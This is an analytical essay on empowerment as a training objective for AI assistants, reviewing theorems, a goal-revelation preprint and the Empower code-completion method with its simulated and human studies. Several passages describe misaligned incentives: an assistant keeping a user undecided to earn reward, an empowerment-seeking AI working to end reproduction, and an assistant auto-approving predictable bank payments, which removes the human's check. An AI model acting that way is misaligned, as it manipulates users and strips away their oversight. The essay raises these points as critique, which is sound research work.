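The argument also assumes, in effect, that each person has a fixed budget of reward to divide among all the states of the world, and that every division is equally likely. In a world with 100 states, a person's favourite state would on average receive only about 5% of the budget, whereas someone who simply wants to be in the kitchen would put all of it there. Myers and colleagues say the argument would work for other distributions with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want, but a designer would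 have to know something about people's goals to calculate it.

The theorem also requires that every state can be reached eventually. The proof relies on this to show that where the person is in the distant future does not depend on where she is now or what she does next, which is true only if no choice is permanent. Suppose she walks through one of two doors, and it locks behind her permanently. Even if she chooses at random, with β close to zero, her choice has about 1 bit of influence on where she ends up, while the right-hand side of the inequality is close to zero, so the inequality is false.

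Finally, the horizon must be long, with γ close to 1. Total reward cannot exceed 1, so each step counts for less as the horizon grows. With γ at 0.999, an action that gets the person to her favourite place ten steps sooner adds at most 0.01 to her total reward. If her β is 5, she would choose that action over a useless one only about 51% of the time. So in the one case the theorem covers, a person with a fixed β acts almost at random.

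The proof has two main steps. First, a single action has no lasting effect on the distant future, so a person's actions are related to that future only because both reflect the goal she keeps pursuing. Her actions therefore carry no more information about the distant future than they do about her goal. Second, if she is Boltzmann-rational, her actions reveal her goal only to the extent that it makes some actions worth more to her than others, so the reward at stake limits how much information they carry. In this setting, effective empowerment measures how much her actions reveal about her goal more than what she can cause.

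Because reward cannot exceed 1, the inequality also limits empowerment. A person with a β of 1 could have at most 0.195 bits of effective empowerment over a whole episode. The single choice at the fork between kitchen and garden contributed 0.28 bits, so the theorem does not apply even to that simple example.

Where the theorem holds, raising the lower bound need not raise the reward. Suppose β is 1 and one assistant gives a person an $\mathcal{E}$ of 0.01, which guarantees her an average reward of at least 0.27. A second assistant doubles $\mathcal{E}$ to 0.02, which raises the guarantee to 0.38. Her actual reward could be 0.8 with the first assistant and 0.4 with the second, since both are above their guarantees. The guarantee is also weaker for people who pursue their goals more reliably, meaning those with a higher β. If β is 10, the first assistant's guarantee falls to 0.03.

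### Being well placed for an unknown reward

Ji and colleagues asked a similar question about potential empowerment, which they defined for an agent that chooses among skills. Each skill is a complete policy, such as "go left and stay there". The potential empowerment of a state is the largest possible mutual information between the skill the agent chooses there and a later state. They proved that states with high potential empowerment are central, in the sense that the skills available from them lead to very different futures.

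Examples from two grids fit the intuition behind the hypothesis that more empowerment means more goals reached. In one small simulated grid, a key at the end of a hallway opened the closed parts of a room. An agent that sought potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the room, from which it could reach anywhere quickly. In a grid divided by a wall with a gap, the most empowered position was in the gap if the horizon was long enough.

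Ji and colleagues then considered an agent that learns what it wants only after arriving at a state, and picks the skill that suits it best. They proved that, in a world with finitely many states, the agent's average reward is at least about 0.34 for each bit of mutual information between skills and later states. The proof assumes that the rewards of different states are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and that no state is favoured in advance. For the working four-button panel, with the four rooms as the only states, the theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.69, while the person can expect 2.06. The theorem does not require a long horizon or reversible choices, so it covers more situations than the 2024 result, but it assumes that the agent always identifies its best skill.

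This result is also a lower bound, and it does not show that the more empowered of two states is better. In the paper's example, an agent at one starting point can reliably reach either of two places. From another, it can aim for any of three places, but it reaches the intended one only 77% of the time and each of the others 12% of the time. The first starting point has 1 bit of empowerment and an average reward of 0.80, while the second has 0.57 bits and an average reward of 0.95. Part of the difference in reward comes from a convention that gives rewards a wider spread in worlds with more states. With equal spread, the first starting point would be slightly better. But if the agent at the second reached its intended place 80% of the time, the second would have the higher average reward even with equal spread, and its empowerment would still be only 0.66 bits.

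The guarantee fails altogether when states are continuous and rewards vary smoothly. Suppose a person can put her cup down at any of 1,024 points inside a circle one centimetre across. Ignoring delay, this choice gives her 10 bits of empowerment. If her reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the best point is at most 0.01 units better than the worst. Adding more points inside the circle can raise her empowerment without limit, but the difference in reward still can't exceed 0.01 units.

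Even in finite worlds, the guarantee depends on rewards being evenly spread. It drops to zero if a person is certain to value two particular states equally. Ji and colleagues also construct worlds where an agent can control which of any number of states it ends up in, so its empowerment can be arbitrarily large, but its choice never affects its reward. An example would be a person who liked every room she could reach equally well. Real people are indifferent to most differences between states, such as the exact position of every object on a desk. The assumption of evenly spread rewards therefore excludes most ordinary goals, and Ji and colleagues describe their work as only a partial answer to the hypothesis.

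### From attaining goals to having influence

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a November 2026 preprint by Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig, starts from goals instead of rewards. It connects empowerment to individual power, the measure built from how likely a person is to reach each goal on a list. The link between the two is goal revelation, the number of bits an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens.

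Suppose the person has one of N goals, each equally likely, and no course of events satisfies more than one of them. Write G for her goal, ξ for the sequence of states that follows, A for her actions and s for the current state. Then

$$B(s) \le I(G;\xi\mid s) \le I(A\to\xi\mid s) \le \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s).$$

$B(s)$ is a lower bound on the next term, goal revelation, and it rises with her individual power. If she usually reaches whichever goal she pursues, an observer can guess her goal from the outcome, so the outcome must contain at least a certain amount of information about that goal. The term with the arrow is directed information, a form of mutual information for actions that respond to events along the way, and it represents effective empowerment. It is at least as large as goal revelation because her goal affects events only through her actions. Potential empowerment is the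 largest of the four because it is a maximum.

The four quantities can be equal. Suppose each button on the four-button panel opens the intended room 90% of the time and otherwise opens one of the other three at random. If the person wants one of the four rooms and presses its button, each quantity is 1.37 bits when the exponent ζ is 1. But any of them can also be large while the one before it is zero. If individual power is high, empowerment must be fairly high too, but high empowerment does not guarantee that the person can reach any of their goals.

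### Influence over things that do not matter

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with an example in which a person stands in a hub connected to four rooms, each of which is one of her possible goals. Beside her is a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. A robot can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches. She has three steps in which to act.

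| What the robot allows | Potential empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching her goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switches work and the rooms are blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| The rooms are open and the switches are frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

With the switches, she has eight choices at each step, because she can flip any one of seven or do nothing. Over three steps this allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. With the rooms, she can enter one of four at any of three moments or stay in the hub throughout, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her potential empowerment would give her the switches. It would make the same choice if it counted only the state after the last step, as in the original definition, because the switches then give 6 bits and the rooms 2.32. The gap grows without limit as the robot adds switches or steps.

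Measuring a person's empowerment by her influence on the state of the world, rather than by what she perceives, would not solve this problem, because the switches are part of the world and their positions really change. Cannell recommends this measure because, in a world made of text, a command that echoes back whatever she types would bring her empowerment close to its maximum if it were measured by what she perceives.

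Effective empowerment gives a better answer as long as the person ignores the board. If she keeps trying the blocked doors, her actions change nothing, so she has no effective empowerment until the robot opens the rooms. But if she flips switches at random instead, her effective empowerment can reach the full 9 bits even though every room is still blocked.

### An interface that does the opposite

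The counterexample for goal revelation involves a rewired interface. Suppose a person is equally likely to want to go to the kitchen or the garden, and has a button for each. Each button works 90% of the time, and otherwise nothing happens. An observer who sees her arrive knows where she wanted to go, and one who sees nothing happen learns nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now someone swaps the wires without telling her. She presses the kitchen button when she wants the kitchen, and 90% of the time she ends up in the garden. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out her goal from where she arrives, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. Her empowerment is also unchanged, as it was when the paths at the fork were swapped. But her chance of getting where she wants has fallen from 90% to zero, and the floor $B$ from 0.53 bits to zero.

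Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that any measure that stays the same when outcomes are reassigned to different goals cannot guarantee that a person will reach any of those goals. An assistant rewarded only for such a measure gets the same reward whether or not outcomes are matched to the right goals.

A person who notices the swap can press the other button. Reddy, Levine and Dragan, who raised the example of the reassigned keyboard, used this kind of adaptation. They assumed that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, and added a reward term favouring commands that depend clearly on the situation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead recommend measuring whether people attain their goals. This would reveal the swap without any assumption about noise, but it again requires a list of goals and a model of how the person acts.

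### How often the measures agree

Both counterexamples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person could take any of eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and she took the action most likely to achieve hers. On average across states, potential empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits, and the floor was 0.274 bits.

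The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two random rankings of 50 states would share a top state only 2% of the time, so the preprint's comparison to a coin flip understates this agreement. The disagreements were also mostly minor, since the state with the most goal revelation ranked, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

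The comparison between empowerment and the floor matters most for assistance, because the floor rises with the person's ability to reach her goals. Their rankings of the states had a correlation of 0.58 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), the weakest of the three pairs. The environments also favoured agreement, because they contained no irrelevant outcomes and no rewired actions. An ordinary house or computer screen has many details that a person can change but does not care about.

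A language model did the preprint's derivations and wrote its code under one author's direction, and the authors take responsibility for the result. The two counterexamples are small enough to check by hand, so accepting them requires little trust in that process.

### A person who has made up her mind

The results on goal revelation also show a difficulty with effective empowerment. If a person always acts the same way for a given goal, anyone who knows the goal can predict her actions, so the actions carry no further information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximising this kind of influence and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", because maximising the influence requires randomness, which a person pursuing a goal avoids.

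For example, a person who is undecided between two rooms and picks each half the time has 1 bit of effective empowerment. Once she has decided and goes to her favourite 99% of the time, she has 0.08 bits. Her abilities haven't changed, and she is probably better off. But an assistant rewarded for her effective empowerment would lose more than 90% of its reward by helping her decide, and none by keeping her undecided.

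As with the lit rooms, the result depends on what the assistant knows. If four people each always go to a different room, an assistant that cannot tell them apart measures 2 bits of influence, and one that recognises each person measures zero. The second assistant has no reason to keep the doors open, even though it knows which door each person needs. In the theorem from Myers and colleagues, the calculation takes into account everything the person has done so far, so her actions count only until her past behaviour has revealed her goal.

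Potential empowerment avoids this problem because it depends on what she could do, but returning to it also brings back the problem of the board of switches. To rule out both failures, the measure has to include some account of which outcomes matter to people.

### Commitments

Even with such an account, an assistant may discourage people from making commitments. In Myers and colleagues' example of having a child, the family then has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, which an empowerment reward counts as a loss. If the number of possible destinations falls from 64 to 8, the family's potential empowerment over its holidays drops from 6 bits to 3. A child also makes new experiences possible, but whether these make up for the lost bits doesn't depend on whether the family wants a child.

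Individual power has a similar problem, because it gives every goal on its list the same weight. Suppose a person has a 0.9 chance of attaining each of three goals. Having a child would reduce each of these chances to 0.5 but give her a 0.9 chance of a family life that was previously out of reach. With ζ = 2, her individual power would fall from 1.28 to 0.64 bits, even if family life is the only one of the four goals she cares about.

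Option value, as Kreps defined it, does not have this fault. If a person is certain that she wants a child, giving up other options to have one does not lower the value of her choices. But to use his formula, an assistant would have to ask her what she wants or infer it.

Cannell largely accepts that empowerment has this consequence. He thinks an AI that seeks to empower a narrow group of specific people may try to end reproduction, and that this becomes less likely as the group widens to humanity in general. An assistant that seeks to empower only its single user falls at the narrow end of this range.

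## A code-completion assistant trained with an empowerment signal

An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment has a reason to keep a person undecided, because it gets no reward for predictable actions. A method for training coding assistants makes better use of predictability by having the assistant type a programmer's next few words when they are easy to predict. Typing those words herself would give her little influence over the finished program.

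Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) call this method Empower in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, and believe it is the first to train language-model agents with an empowerment objective. Five of the paper's six authors also worked on ESR. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Coding assistants often start a suggestion well and then run on into code the programmer did not want. If she accepts the whole block, she has to find and fix the part based on a wrong guess. The assistant could ask her what she wants, but questions interrupt her work. Ellis and colleagues' method, Empower, instead trains the assistant to stop writing where her intentions become hard to predict.

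### Choosing where to stop

The programmer and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees the program so far and suggests text to add. The programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion and then types something herself, or she declares the program finished.

Empower trains the assistant on existing programs, so nobody has to use or rate it during training. The procedure picks a program, cuts it at a random point, and treats everything before the cut as what the programmer has typed. The assistant then learns to produce the text that came next, which Ellis and colleagues assume the programmer would have accepted. The procedure must also determine how much of that text to include.

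Write $\ell_{1:n}$ for the first n tokens of the program and $\hat\pi$ for the probabilities that a language model assigns to what follows. Empower keeps the next $i^*$ tokens, where

$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\}.$$

The probability in this formula is the joint probability of the whole stretch, the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls with every token that is less than certain. The designer chooses the threshold η, which limits the total surprise of the stretch, and the stretch ends before the token that would exceed that limit.

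For example, suppose a programmer has typed "for i in", and the stored program goes on with "range(n):" and then, on the next line, "total += scores[i]". A model might assign these probabilities:

| Next token | Its probability | Joint probability so far | Surprise so far, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| range | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| (n | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| ): | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| new line and indent | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
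| total | 0.20 | 0.17 | 2.53 |
| += | 0.90 | 0.16 | 2.68 |
| scores | 0.30 | 0.05 | 4.42 |

With η at 0.32 bits, Empower keeps the first four tokens, so the assistant learns to finish the line that opens the loop and leave the loop's contents to the programmer. Ellis and colleagues run this selection once over the whole collection of programs, before training. They then fine-tune the assistant by training an existing language model further on the selected examples.

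The probabilities come from the same language model before fine-tuning. Ellis and colleagues withhold from it the problem the program is meant to solve. A model that knew the problem could predict much more of the solution, so the selected stretches would extend past the points where an assistant that sees only the code has to guess.

### From predictable text to empowerment

Ellis and colleagues start from the effective empowerment of the programmer's next token. Write $\ell^H_{n+1}$ for that token and $\ell^+$ for the text at some later time. Then

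$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\,\ell^+\mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid \ell^+,\ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative, so a token cannot carry more information about the later text than there was uncertainty about the token. If the token was highly predictable, writing it gave the programmer almost no influence over what came after.

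Calculating the entropy requires the probability of everything the programmer might type. Ellis and colleagues substitute a language model's probabilities for the programmer's and use a single sample, the token that the stored program contains. They estimate the entropy as $-\log\hat\pi$ of that token, which they call a rough approximation that works well in practice.

An entropy estimate from a single sample can be far from the true value. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and its only alternative has 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The estimate is 0.15 bits when the stored program contains the common token and 3.32 bits when it contains the rare one. With η at 0.32, Empower continues past the common token and stops before the rare one, although the entropy is the same in both cases. Over many programs, the assistant mostly learns to write the common token.

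The inequality supports only half of the reasoning behind Empower. Entropy is an upper bound on the mutual information, so low entropy implies that the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write the text. But high entropy at the stopping point does not imply that her next token will have much influence, because the mutual information could be anywhere between zero and the entropy.

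### Unpredictable choices and important ones

Much of what is hard to predict in a program is arbitrary. A programmer can add one to a counter by writing "i += 1" or "i = i + 1". If she uses each form half the time, her choice has 1 bit of entropy, but nothing she writes afterwards has to depend on it.

A variable name is a harder case. Suppose she is equally likely to call a running sum "total" or "result". She will use the name again further down, so the later text reveals her choice, and even an exact calculation of mutual information would give about 1 bit. But the program behaves the same with either name, so the choice, like the board of switches beside the blocked rooms, gives her real influence over something she has no reason to care about.

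Ellis and colleagues' model of the interaction makes this worse. Nobody can delete text in it, so if "later text" means the whole program at a later time, it always contains the token she typed. The subtracted term in the equation is then zero and empowerment equals entropy, so every unpredictable token counts in full, including the arbitrary ones.

A predictable token can also be important. Suppose programmers at a certain point write "<" 95% of the time and "<=" the other 5%. The entropy is only 0.29 bits, and "<" uses 0.07 bits of the budget, so Empower trains the assistant to write it. If this program needs "<=", the suggestion introduces a bug that is easy to overlook.

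These two errors differ in how much work they cause the programmer. If the assistant stops at an arbitrary name, she types one word. If it makes a predictable choice that is wrong for her, she may accept the mistake and spend a long time finding it. Raising or lowering η makes one error rarer and the other more common, but it cannot separate important choices from unimportant ones.

### An objective or a rule for stopping when unsure

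Ellis and colleagues argue that when an assistant completes predictable text, the programmer sooner reaches a point where many continuations are possible. They say her next action is more empowered there than it would have been in the middle of routine code, and that this kind of help is useful to most people, whatever their goal.

This argument has some merit, because a model that does not know the programmer's goal has to average over the goals she might have, and so can confidently predict only the text that nearly all of them require. Suppose the code so far fits three equally likely programs, each of which has to begin by reading a number. The model gives the line that reads the number a probability near 1, then gives each of the three ways of continuing a probability of one third, which is an entropy of 1.58 bits. An assistant that stops after the shared line has done the work common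 to all three programs and left the choice between them to the programmer. The robot with the four doors would have helped in much the same way by opening both doors that its owner might use.

But the algorithm never measures how much influence the programmer has after a suggestion. The ESR objective from Myers and colleagues includes the influence of a person's later actions. Ellis and colleagues describe their quantity as the same objective with γ set to zero, which counts only the present moment and leaves out the later gain in influence that motivates the method. Training also involves no reward and no trial and error. The assistant learns to reproduce stretches of existing programs, so it has no way to discover a suggestion that would open up new possibilities for the programmer.

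An engineer who had never heard of empowerment could arrive at the same rule. The joint probability of a stretch is the model's estimate of the chance that the programmer would type exactly that text, so requiring it to exceed 0.80 is a way to aim for suggestions that are right at least 80% of the time. A true empowerment objective would sometimes give a different result. For example, it would write past a choice between two equivalent ways of adding one to a counter, whereas Empower stops there.

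The method still infers what people want, although Ellis and colleagues present it as making no attempt to infer the person's goal. Predicting what someone will type next is a guess about their immediate intentions, and the assistant's instructions in the experiments tell it to "try to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be". Empower avoids acting on the guess when it is too uncertain.

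Empower is therefore better described as a rule for stopping when unsure, partly justified by empowerment, than as a method for maximising anyone's empowerment. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, the lay summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* comes close to this description, saying that the assistant trains on text "that it is confident every human would write". Because the training programs are fixed, the simpler rule also avoids a danger of the full objective, which could reward the assistant for making a programmer less predictable or changing her habits.

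### Helping a simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a language model in the programmer's place. They had Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, make one attempt at each of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. They used all the resulting programs as training data, including those that failed, so the "human" text in the experiment came from a model.

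Gemma also simulated the programmer. It received 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of competition problems, while the assistant received only the code written so far. In each round, Gemma wrote an assessment of the assistant's suggestion, then accepted it, rejected it or declared the program finished. Unless it had declared the program finished, Gemma then added up to ten tokens of its own. The exchange lasted at most 50 rounds.

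Gemma could not change anything already in the program, so accepting a single bad suggestion could ruin it, which favours a cautious assistant. But Gemma could write only 500 tokens itself, in 50 rounds of ten, so it could not complete a longer program without accepting suggestions, which favours a less cautious one. The published results do not include a programmer working alone, so they compare assistants with one another but don't show how much any of them helped.

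Ellis and colleagues used three small language models as assistants, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They compared Empower, with η set to 0.32, against the same models without fine-tuning, whose suggestions were either unrestricted or capped at a fixed length. They also compared it against models fine-tuned on the next 10 or 20 tokens of the same programs, or on a random number of tokens up to 30. They then repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote new training programs and acted as the programmer.

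The main measure was Pass@1, the percentage of problems for which the finished program passed every test. The table compares Empower with the best result in each group of alternatives:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best fixed-length training | Best untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 8.6% |
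| Llama | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row. The standard errors are between one and about two percentage points, so most of its leads are very unlikely to be due to chance. The exception is Qwen3-8B helping Llama, where Empower led an untrained assistant by only two points.

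The fixed-length assistants are the most informative comparison, because they learned from the same programs as Empower and differed only in where each training example stopped. With Llama as the programmer, every fixed-length version did worse than the same model without this training, capped at ten tokens per suggestion. This makes sense, because training an assistant always to write the next 20 tokens teaches it to keep writing even when it has no basis for choosing what comes next.

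Llama's choices also show that an assistant whose suggestions are accepted more often isn't necessarily more helpful. Llama accepted 54% to 60% of the suggestions from untrained assistants capped at ten tokens and only 32% to 49% of Empower's, but the programs it wrote with Empower passed more often. Keeping suggestions short was therefore not enough to match Empower's pass rate in the simulation.

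The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports that Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. The paper's tables do not support this figure. With Gemma as the programmer, the average increase across the three assistants is 117% compared with training on 20 tokens and 110% compared with training on 10. With Llama, it is 98% and 89%. The largest increase for any single assistant over any fixed-length version is 191%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure and every other simulation result, as well as an earlier statement that Empower made 38% fewer suggestions to human users. It also describes the training data as "human-written text", although the assistants in the 2025 experiments were not trained on such text.

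### Counting the programmer's effort

Pass@1 takes no account of how much work the programmer did. An assistant could score well because the programmer ignored it and solved the problem unaided, or because she read through pages of bad suggestions to find a few good ones. Ellis and colleagues therefore introduced the discounted pass rate, which gives each problem a score of

$$\text{DPR} = \begin{cases} 0.999^{\,0.1\,\times\,\text{tokens read}\; +\; 0.5\,\times\,\text{tokens written}} & \text{if the program is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

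and then averages over all problems. Writing a token counts five times as much as reading one, because it is often harder to produce code than to check it. If a programmer reads 400 suggested tokens, writes 200 herself and ends up with a correct program, the exponent is 40 + 100 = 140 and the score is 0.87. If she had to read 1,000 tokens, the score would be 0.82.

Empower had the highest discounted pass rate with every assistant model and both programmers. With Gemma as the programmer, its Llama assistant scored 0.150, and the best alternative scored 0.057. But the discount is mild. With Gemma, every assistant's discounted rate was 81% to 90% of its ordinary pass rate, and Empower's proportional loss was no smaller than the untrained assistants'. Its advantage came from solving more problems, not from saving the programmer effort on the solved ones.

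### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 human programmers. Each used Python to simulate either a player walking on a grid with squares of lava or a keyboard with special keys that change what the user types. Participants first spent 25 minutes on their problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in a random order hidden from the researcher.

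Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was an Empower version with η set to 4, and the other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer them, but do not report the pilot's size or results.

Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more in practice (p = 0.015), and 11 (61%) said its suggestions were more relevant (p = 0.240), a result that chance could easily produce. Both p-values match a one-sided binomial test, which gives the probability that at least that many people would pick Empower if everyone chose by tossing a coin. A two-sided test also counts equally strong preferences for the other assistant, which doubles the values to 0.031 and 0.48. The overall preference remains significant, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 52% to 94%.

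In the clearest result, 17 of the 18 participants ranked Empower as the assistant whose code they had to delete less often (p = 0.00007).

The editor also recorded what people did:

| | Empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

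The acceptance rate was 1.9 percentage points higher with Empower, a relative increase of 31%. People rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Ellis and colleagues report p = 0.0002 for the difference. A one-sided test gives roughly that value if it treats the nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent. They were not independent, because only 18 people made the decisions and each person has their own habits, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value implies.

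Ellis and colleagues do not report how many participants solved their problem with each assistant, or how quickly. The study therefore shows which assistant people liked and what they did with its suggestions, but not whether Empower helped them reach their goal.

### Whether shorter suggestions explain the preference

Ellis and colleagues attribute the preference to training that "completes the obvious and no more". They add on their project page that the untrained assistant often made wrong assumptions about the user's intent. A simpler explanation is that people preferred the assistant that interrupted them less. Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and each was 47% shorter. A short suggestion is quicker to read, less likely to contain a mistake and easier to remove, whatever rule is used to set its length.

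The deletion figures fit this explanation. People deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower than with the untrained assistant, but Empower's suggestions were about half as long. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the untrained assistant, so they may have kept a larger share of the untrained assistant's text. By the same rough calculation, each person accepted about 17 suggestions (730 characters) from Empower and 21 suggestions (1,690 characters) from the untrained assistant.

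The main study with people would have been fairer if it had also tested the untrained model with a ten-token limit, which would have made its suggestions about as short as Empower's. If most of the untrained assistant's suggestions reached their 20-token limit, they averaged about four characters per token, and at that rate Empower's averaged roughly 11 tokens. Ellis and colleagues did include the ten-token control in the simulation, where Empower beat it.

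Another useful control would apply the stopping rule to the model without fine-tuning it, with the editor cutting off each suggestion when its joint probability fell below a threshold. If people liked that version as much as Empower, the benefit would come from the threshold, and fine-tuning on selected text would add little apart from convenience.

### Two very different thresholds

The simulation and the human study both tested Empower, but the two versions behaved differently because they used different values of η. Ellis and colleagues express the threshold as a joint probability of $2^{-\eta}$, so the logarithm in their formula has base 2. The training text must therefore have a joint probability above 0.80 in the simulation, where η is 0.32, but only above 0.0625 in the human study, where η is 4.

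Machine-learning software usually computes natural logarithms. If the experiments applied the same values of η to natural logarithms, the thresholds would be 0.73 and 0.018. Either way, the human study used a far looser rule.

A stretch of ten tokens needs an average probability of about 0.98 per token to reach a joint probability of 0.80, but only about 0.76 to reach 0.0625. At the strict setting, the stretch has to end before any token with a probability of 0.80 or less, whereas at the loose setting it can include a choice between 15 equally likely options if the other tokens are nearly certain.

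In the earlier example, the loose setting keeps six tokens instead of four. The assistant would finish the line that opens the loop, choose the name "total" and write "+=". It would be assuming that the programmer wants the loop to add something up, a decision Empower was supposed to leave to her. The claim that the assistant completes only the obvious fits the version used in the simulation much better than the version people preferred.

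People may have good reasons to prefer the looser version. They can delete a bad suggestion, which Gemma could not, so a wrong guess does them less harm. An assistant that makes suggestions only when it is almost certain may also save too little typing to be useful. But the right threshold then depends on how harmful mistakes are for a particular person and task, and the theory of empowerment does not specify it. Ellis and colleagues had to find it by asking people which version they liked, much as Du and colleagues tuned the weight on empowerment by counting successful landings.

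### Beyond competition problems

Ellis and colleagues point out that all their experiments used competition-style problems, and that ordinary software may need a more reliable estimate of what people are likely to write. Competition programs are short, and many begin with the same few lines to read the input. In a large company's code, the next line may depend on conventions recorded in other files, and a general language model would fail to predict much of that code even when every employee could guess it. Empower would then stop too early. The study's participants had also just spent 25 minutes on the same problem, so they may already have known what they wanted to write. Someone still looking for an approach might prefer a longer suggestion, even if it is partly wrong.

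They expect the method to work in other areas, such as writing prose and operating applications, and suggest that an assistant could detect when a person would predictably take an action and then take it automatically. That would remove a safeguard in the coding assistant, whose suggestions have no effect until the programmer accepts them. Suppose a person approves 95 of every 100 payments that her bank asks her to confirm, and the assistant cannot tell in advance which five she will refuse. The assistant would give each payment a 0.95 probability of approval, which passes even the strict threshold, so it would approve all 100.

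## Defining and measuring a user's empowerment in a conversation

For code completion, Ellis and colleagues could treat the program written so far as the state and the programmer's responses and typing as her actions. A conversation has no such obvious state or actions. Suppose a person asks a chat assistant whether to take a job in another city. Her influence could mean her effect on the assistant's reply, on the letter they draft to the employer, or on where she lives next year. Calculating her empowerment requires deciding what counts as her action and as the later state, how far ahead to look, and whether the assistant is part of her environment.

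### What the formula needs

The user's action could be her message, word for word. Even a short message can take an enormous number of forms, most of which differ only in wording. Her action could instead be the decision the message expresses, such as "make it shorter". This leaves far fewer actions, but someone has to sort messages into decisions. The action could also be something she does later, like signing a contract, which the assistant usually cannot see.

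The transcript is the easiest state to use because the assistant has all of it. But it contains everything the user typed, as the program text does in code completion, so a useful definition has to exclude her words from the later state. Her beliefs would be a better state when she came for information, but nobody can observe them directly. If an explanation changes her mind, the change doesn't appear in the transcript unless she mentions it.

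Empowerment is easiest to measure over a horizon of one turn. However, the theorem from Myers and colleagues that links effective empowerment to reward applies only to very long horizons, so it gives no reason to expect that a user's influence over the next reply will help her get what she wants.

The assistant must be treated as part of the user's environment, because in a conversation the user affects the text almost entirely through the assistant's replies. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate empowerment this way in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, averaging over the assistant's possible responses to each action the user might take. The ESR formula instead holds the assistant's action fixed and measures what the user's action adds. That makes sense on a grid where both move at once, but in a chat the reply comes after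 the message, so holding the reply fixed would make the user's influence on it zero, however obedient the assistant was.

Her influence also depends on what she knows about the assistant. A user who doesn't know that it can produce a spreadsheet won't ask for one, but channel capacity still counts the spreadsheet among her options. The power measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* can leave it out, because its model of human behaviour includes what people know about the AI's actions.

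These choices lead to at least three different definitions of a user's empowerment:

| What the user influences | Her action | Later state | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply | A message | The assistant's next reply | One turn |
| The finished work | A decision, such as approving a draft | The final document or program | One project |
| Her life afterwards | A decision or a later deed | Her circumstances | Weeks to years |

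### Influence on the reply

Suppose a user has a draft letter and can ask for one of four edits: shorten it, make it warmer, make it more formal, or translate it into Spanish. If the assistant always obeys, her request determines which of four different results she gets, so the channel from her request to the reply carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Now suppose the assistant ignores half of her requests at random and returns the letter unchanged. If she asks for each edit equally often, the unchanged letter comes back half the time and each edited version one eighth of the time. The entropy of the reply is then

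$$H(Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + 4\times\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

Given her request, two results are equally likely, so H(Y | X) is 1 bit. The channel therefore carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and no other way of choosing requests would raise that number. Information theorists call this an erasure channel because each signal either arrives intact or visibly fails to arrive. The user can repeat a failed request, and she needs two attempts on average to convey her 2 bits.

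The capacity depends heavily on how the assistant fails:

| What the assistant does | Channel capacity | Chance of the requested edit |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every request | 2 bits | 100% |
| Ignores half at random and returns the letter unchanged | 1 bit | 50% |
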